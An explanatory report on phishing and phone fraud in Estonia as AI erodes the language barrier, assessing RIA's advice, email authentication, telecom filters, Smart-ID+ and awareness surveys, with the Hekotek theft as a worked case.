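AI can probably write Estonian well enough for phishing emails. RIA's testers had to correct ChatGPT's Estonian for the phishing experiment in the 2024 edition, but the models have improved a lot since. In *Kuidas AI eesti keelt õppis*, an October 2026 column in Vooremaa, the journalist Made Sultson quotes an answer in ordinary Estonian from Google's AI about work on the main square in Jõgeva. One answer is weak evidence of how well a model writes Estonian in general, but a phishing email is only a few sentences long, and a criminal can generate many versions and send the best.

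Correct Estonian may now do little to reassure people, even in genuine messages. Police have been sending emails in Estonian from official police addresses to offer compensation to possible victims of a phone scam network led by Artur Yermolayev. Prosecutors identified nearly 500 possible victims, but many haven't replied. In Daily Baltic's *Estonian phone scam victims may receive compensation this year* (2026), state prosecutor Jürgen Hõva suggests that some of them may suspect another scam.

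Speech is harder to judge. On a scam call, the software must understand an upset person on a poor line, reply without a long pause and sound like a bank employee. Elisa evidently trusts an AI to keep scammers talking, but the announcement doesn't specify in which language. A criminal's system would also have a harder task than Elisa's, because it would have to win someone's trust rather than just waste a criminal's time. RIA's forecast allows for this, because if automated calls cost almost nothing, they could be profitable even when they fail far more often than calls made by people.

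### Other small languages

Finland, Latvia and Lithuania can be compared with Estonia because their languages should have given similar protection, and AI became better at all four languages at about the same time. A jump in fraud losses in all four countries in 2025 would make a shared cause such as AI more likely, while a jump in Estonia alone would suggest the recruitment of Estonian speakers. But recruitment could also explain a shared rise, because a call centre that can hire Estonian speakers can hire Latvian and Lithuanian speakers too. The comparison can't show which cause was responsible without 2025 loss figures that count the same kinds of fraud in each country.

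A survey of 22,200 people in 15 European countries suggests that a small language doesn't offer much protection by itself. Daily Baltic's *AI helps cybercriminals target victims more precisely* (2026) summarises Kristjan Port's commentary on the survey. Denmark, whose language has about six million speakers, had one of the three highest average losses, along with Switzerland and Belgium. Estonia's losses were small compared with the European average, even after the language barrier had fallen. Wealth may matter more than language, since all three countries are richer than Estonia. Port also says that criminals use AI to study people's habits and pick the most profitable targets, which would help them in any language.

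## What does RIA advise, and is there evidence that it works?

RIA's best advice is a set of fixed rules, such as never entering a PIN code during a call you didn't start. These rules protect people equally well however fluent the caller is. There is little evidence on how many people follow them, because RIA mostly reports how many people its campaigns and training reached.

### Spotting a fake or following a rule

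The 2026 edition groups its advice by type of scam. A more useful distinction, which RIA doesn't draw itself, is between advice that relies on spotting a fake and advice that holds however convincing the message is. To spot phishing emails, RIA tells readers to check the sender's actual address, not just the displayed name, and to see whether the links lead to the company's real domain. Its main fixed rules are:

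- Never enter a PIN code because a caller asks for it. A bank may ask for PIN1 to verify your identity, but only if you rang the bank.
- If a message from a supplier or partner seems doubtful, ring them on a number you already know, not one given in the message.
- Require two employees to approve every invoice.
- End the call if the caller asks you to install software such as AnyDesk.

Fluent AI text makes fakes harder to spot because bad Estonian was an obvious sign of a scam and a reason to look for other signs. AI can't give a criminal control of Telia's domain, so checking the sender's address still works, but people have less reason to check when a bill is well written. In one fake Telia bill from 2025, the criminals put a telia.ee address in the displayed name, and the real address followed in angle brackets, where a busy reader could easily miss it.

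The rules don't depend on how convincing the fake is. In November 2025, a company received an emailed invoice with new bank details, apparently from a long-standing supplier. The supplier's details had changed before, so the company wasn't suspicious and paid about €50,000 to fraudsters. A call to the supplier's usual number would have exposed the fraud even if the email had been flawless.

RIA also writes that the best defence is to stay informed about current scams. This advice seems weaker than the PIN rule, because scammers keep changing their stories. Someone who has learned to distrust calls about electricity meters may not recognise a scam call about a letter from a court, even though both callers will ask for a PIN.

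### Blocking emails, websites and calls

RIA advises organisations to set up three kinds of email authentication:

- SPF is a public list of the servers allowed to send email for a domain.
- DKIM adds a digital signature that lets the recipient's server check which domain signed the email and whether anyone has altered it.
- DMARC tells the recipient's server what to do with email that fails these checks.

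Together they make it hard to forge an organisation's exact address, but they don't stop criminals who register a similar domain, break into a real mailbox or put a false address in the display name.

In 2022, when ChatGPT had been available for a month at most, the Estonian Traditional Music Centre lost over €53,000 because its accountant acted on emails that seemed to come from the director. RIA doesn't report whether the criminals forged the director's address or took over the account. A second approver could have stopped the payments in either case, but email authentication could have helped only if the address was forged.

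CERT-EE has developed a phone app called Encrypted DNS, which blocks known malicious websites when people click on links to them. It can't block sites that nobody has identified yet, and it doesn't stop scam phone calls. CERT-EE also takes down scam sites, which protects people without the app too, but only until the criminals put up new ones.

The telecoms company Telia has a similar filter for its customers. According to The Baltic Times' *Telia* (2026), the filter blocked nearly a million threats in two weeks around the New Year. This is the company's own figure, and one customer may account for many blocks, so it is a poor measure of how many thefts the filter prevented.

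Estonia's larger operators have also built joint filters to stop criminals abroad from displaying fake Estonian numbers. Mai Kraft, then head of information security at Elisa, says in Elisa's *Mai Kraft* that the filters can't catch calls from foreign numbers or from local numbers on networks that haven't joined the system. Operators rely on customers' reports to block other numbers, but they don't receive the reports made to the emergency response centre, which covered nearly 11,000 scam calls and messages in 2025.

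The filters do seem to have changed criminals' behavior. ERR News reports fewer foreign calls disguised as local ones, and Telia's Evelin Neerot describes a new pattern of eight to ten calls in a row from different foreign numbers. RIA's advice not to answer unexpected foreign calls is therefore more useful than it was when scammers calling from abroad could display an Estonian number.

Operators are also trying to make scam calls less profitable. Telia has a robot that answers them, which slows the criminals down and, according to Neerot, makes them pay for the call. Elisa introduced an AI system for the same purpose in November 2026. Telecompaper reports that it complements the company's existing detection and blocking. Neither company seems to have published results. The robots would have to take up a noticeable share of the scammers' working hours to make much difference.

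### Smart-ID+

The measure aimed most directly at phone scams is Smart-ID+, a new version of Smart-ID. With the older version, a criminal needs only someone's personal ID code to start a login, and can then talk that person into approving it with PIN1. In December 2025, RIA and the police estimated that fraudsters had got into about 1,500 people's accounts on the state portal eesti.ee this way. The fraudsters wanted to use the personal data stored there to win people's trust and extort money.

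Under the change described in SK ID Solutions' *Estonia’s Government Adopts Smart-ID+ to Strengthen Security* (2026), users logging in on a computer must use the Smart-ID app to scan a QR code on the screen. On a phone, the service opens the app directly. Getting a victim to enter a PIN during a call is no longer enough for a criminal to log in, because the victim's app must also scan the code on the criminal's screen. A criminal might still persuade someone to scan a code sent over WhatsApp, but the codes are dynamic, which should make this harder.

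RIA is adopting Smart-ID+ for state services, but it works only on services that have switched it on. RIA expects Smart-ID+ to slow down some phone scams but calls it "no silver bullet".

No results seem to be available yet, but criminals could still use the old method six months after the announcement. *Warning* (2026), which the postal company Omniva published on 28 July, describes fake couriers who trigger a Smart-ID request during the call and threaten customers who refuse to confirm it. Tähismaa's *Kelmuste ülevaade* (2026) reports that a man in Harku told the police he had entered PIN1 to receive a supposed court letter. Fake Smart-ID support staff then called him on WhatsApp and connected him to a fake police officer.

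More than half of the fraud cases reported to police in the first half of 2026 were multi-step phone scams, according to nra.lv. This doesn't show that Smart-ID+ failed, since the criminals may have been logging in to services that hadn't adopted it.

### Where someone could have stopped the Hekotek theft

The theft from Hekotek is a useful test of these measures because RIA describes it step by step. It began with a call from people posing as Health Insurance Fund staff. It ended with the criminals making 52 transfers worth €1.6 million in two hours from the chief financial officer's computer, using a new Smart-ID account in the officer's name.

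The CFO could have stopped the theft at the start by refusing to give personal information over the phone, as RIA advises, and calling the Health Insurance Fund back. Calling back would also have exposed the later callers who claimed to be from the bank and the police. Refusing to install AnyDesk would have kept the criminals off the computer, but they might still have been able to log in to the bank account from their own device, since they already had a working Smart-ID account.

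The most reliable barrier would probably have been for the bank to refuse any transfer that a second person hadn't approved, because the criminals controlled only one person's identity. RIA instead describes two-person approval as an internal rule that two employees confirm every invoice. That wouldn't have helped, because the criminals made the payments themselves and submitted no invoices.

A second approval also adds little if one employee can hand over both approvers' devices and passwords. The Estonian Artists' Association lost nearly €700,000 after an employee, convinced they were helping the police, handed over all the organisation's devices and passwords.

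The bank might also have noticed the pattern of transfers, which averaged about €31,000 and went out roughly every two minutes and twenty seconds. Legislation that the Finance Ministry described in 2026 as still under debate would let banks stop a suspicious payment and contact the account holder. Banks would have to act before the money leaves, because most payments go through within seconds and the Estonian Banking Association warns that even a quick reaction may be too late. Hekotek is in a legal dispute with its former CFO over who is responsible for the loss.

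Smart-ID+ would probably not have stopped the transfers, because the criminals could have scanned the codes with their own Smart-ID account. It might have prevented them from creating that account if they needed the CFO's approval, but RIA doesn't explain how they created it. Email authentication and Encrypted DNS would have made no difference, because the theft RIA describes involved no email or fake website.

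### How many people follow the advice?

RIA runs an online course and quiz called the Cyber Test. According to RIA's *What did we do in prevention?*, part of the 2026 edition, 426 organisations adopted the new version released in April 2025, and almost 32,000 people, about 2.5% of the population, had used it by the end of the year. RIA also held 15 workshops for nearly 200 older people. These figures measure reach, and RIA doesn't report whether the participants became harder to deceive.

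RIA aimed its largest campaign of 2025 at small and medium-sized companies. In follow-up research, more than half of those in the target group who noticed it had looked for more information or planned to improve their company's security. This is weak evidence for RIA's conclusion that the campaign "proved effective", because RIA doesn't report how many people noticed it, and those who did may already have been more interested in security. The figure also includes people who only planned improvements and may not have made them.

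The best data on habits come from a survey that RIA has run with Statistics Estonia for seven years. It asks people what they have done to protect themselves online.

| Habit | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, unique passwords | 64.1% | 74.8% |
| Checking links or attachments | 62.4% | 70.7% |
| Using secure software | 67.9% | 59.0% |
| Two-factor authentication for email and social networks | Not asked | 57.0% |
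| Background checks on companies | 39.8% | 38.3% |
| Backing up personal data elsewhere | Not asked | 35.1% |
| Changing security settings | 28.6% | 31.8% |

People are best at choosing passwords and checking links, and both habits have become more common. However, checking links is a way of spotting fakes, and none of the habits in the table concerns phone calls or PIN codes. Background checks, which could protect people from fake shops and investment platforms, were slightly less common in 2025 than in 2019. The answers are also self-reported, and someone who usually checks links may skip it when in a hurry.

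More than 90% of people in Estonia know about the fraud schemes in circulation, according to surveys cited by the Banking Association, yet 3,685 people, about 0.3% of the population, fell victim in 2025. Awareness may still help, because in principle every victim could have been among the up to 10% who didn't know about the schemes. Urmet Tambre of the North Prefecture told ERR News that knowing the schemes is the only thing that makes people hang up. Police could test this by asking victims whether they had heard of the scheme before the call.

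### Why rising losses don't settle the matter

Losses rose to €29 million in 2025 despite this work. The size of the increase is uncertain because nra.lv cites a police total of €16 million for 2024, twice the figure RIA published. If the police total is right, losses nearly doubled rather than more than tripled.

Losses depend on how many people criminals call and how convincing they are, as well as on how people respond. According to Lenta.ru, Jaagup Toompuu, who heads the police's fraud centre, says Ukrainian call centres mainly targeted Russian speakers in 2022 but began targeting everyone in Estonia at the start of 2025. Campaigns could have prevented many thefts that year even if the additional calls caused total losses to rise. RIA's campaign on PIN codes ran only at the end of the year, too late to affect most of the 2025 losses.

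Raids on Ukrainian call centres in August 2026 reduced phone fraud losses much faster than any campaign could be expected to. Estonia's losses that month were the lowest in two years, according to Lenta.ru. Lithuania's losses halved over three months, and a banker quoted in Diena.lt's *Sukčiavimo aukų statistikoje* also linked the change to Ukraine. It would be wrong to credit RIA's campaigns with the fall in Estonia or to blame them for the rise in 2025.

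RIA could get better evidence by sending harmless test scams to people who had seen a campaign and to a comparable group who hadn't. It already sends test emails to organisations.

### Real police officers taken for fraudsters

Some victims now refuse to cooperate with the police because they think the officers are the scammers. Valmar Viitak, who heads the North Prefecture's serious crimes unit, describes such cases in Daily Baltic's *Fraud victims often trust scammers over police* (2026). Sometimes a relative warns the police that someone is about to hand money to a stranger. When officers arrive, the victim asks for a code word agreed on with the scammers. The officers don't know it, which seems to confirm that they are impostors.

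This is due less to public warnings than to the criminals, who spend days or weeks persuading victims that they are part of a secret police operation and must not tell anyone. The code word resembles good security advice, but it doesn't protect victims because the criminals supplied it. Victims could check the story by calling the police on a publicly listed number.

More general caution also has drawbacks. Swedbank has seen a slight increase in customers who doubt that a caller is from the bank. They can hang up and ring customer service, which is a small inconvenience and what they should do. Couriers face a harder problem. In Baltic News' *Fear of fraud causing people to ignore calls from couriers and police*, the head of Jet Express says the company now asks senders to call recipients first and give them the courier's number. Even then, it sometimes has to return the parcel after two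 or three attempts.

### A plan for the state

RIA's advice is mostly for individuals and companies, but a 2026 white paper co-written by its director general, Joonas Heiter, considers what governments should do about AI-era cyberattacks. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* summarises its argument that AI has made attacks cheaper, faster and easier to scale, so a country can't defend everything and must choose what to protect.

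The paper proposes six policies. Governments should name in law the functions that must keep running and rehearse backups for them, strengthen shared systems such as digital identity, and enforce security standards through independent audits. They should also give defenders advance legal authority to act quickly, plan the cyber workforce as a national resource, and disclose incidents promptly.

These proposals are mainly about keeping the state running and trusted during an attack, and the ministry's summary doesn't mention scam calls. The proposal most relevant to fraud is stronger digital identity. Smart-ID+ is a small example, because it makes a login harder to steal even when the victim believes the caller.
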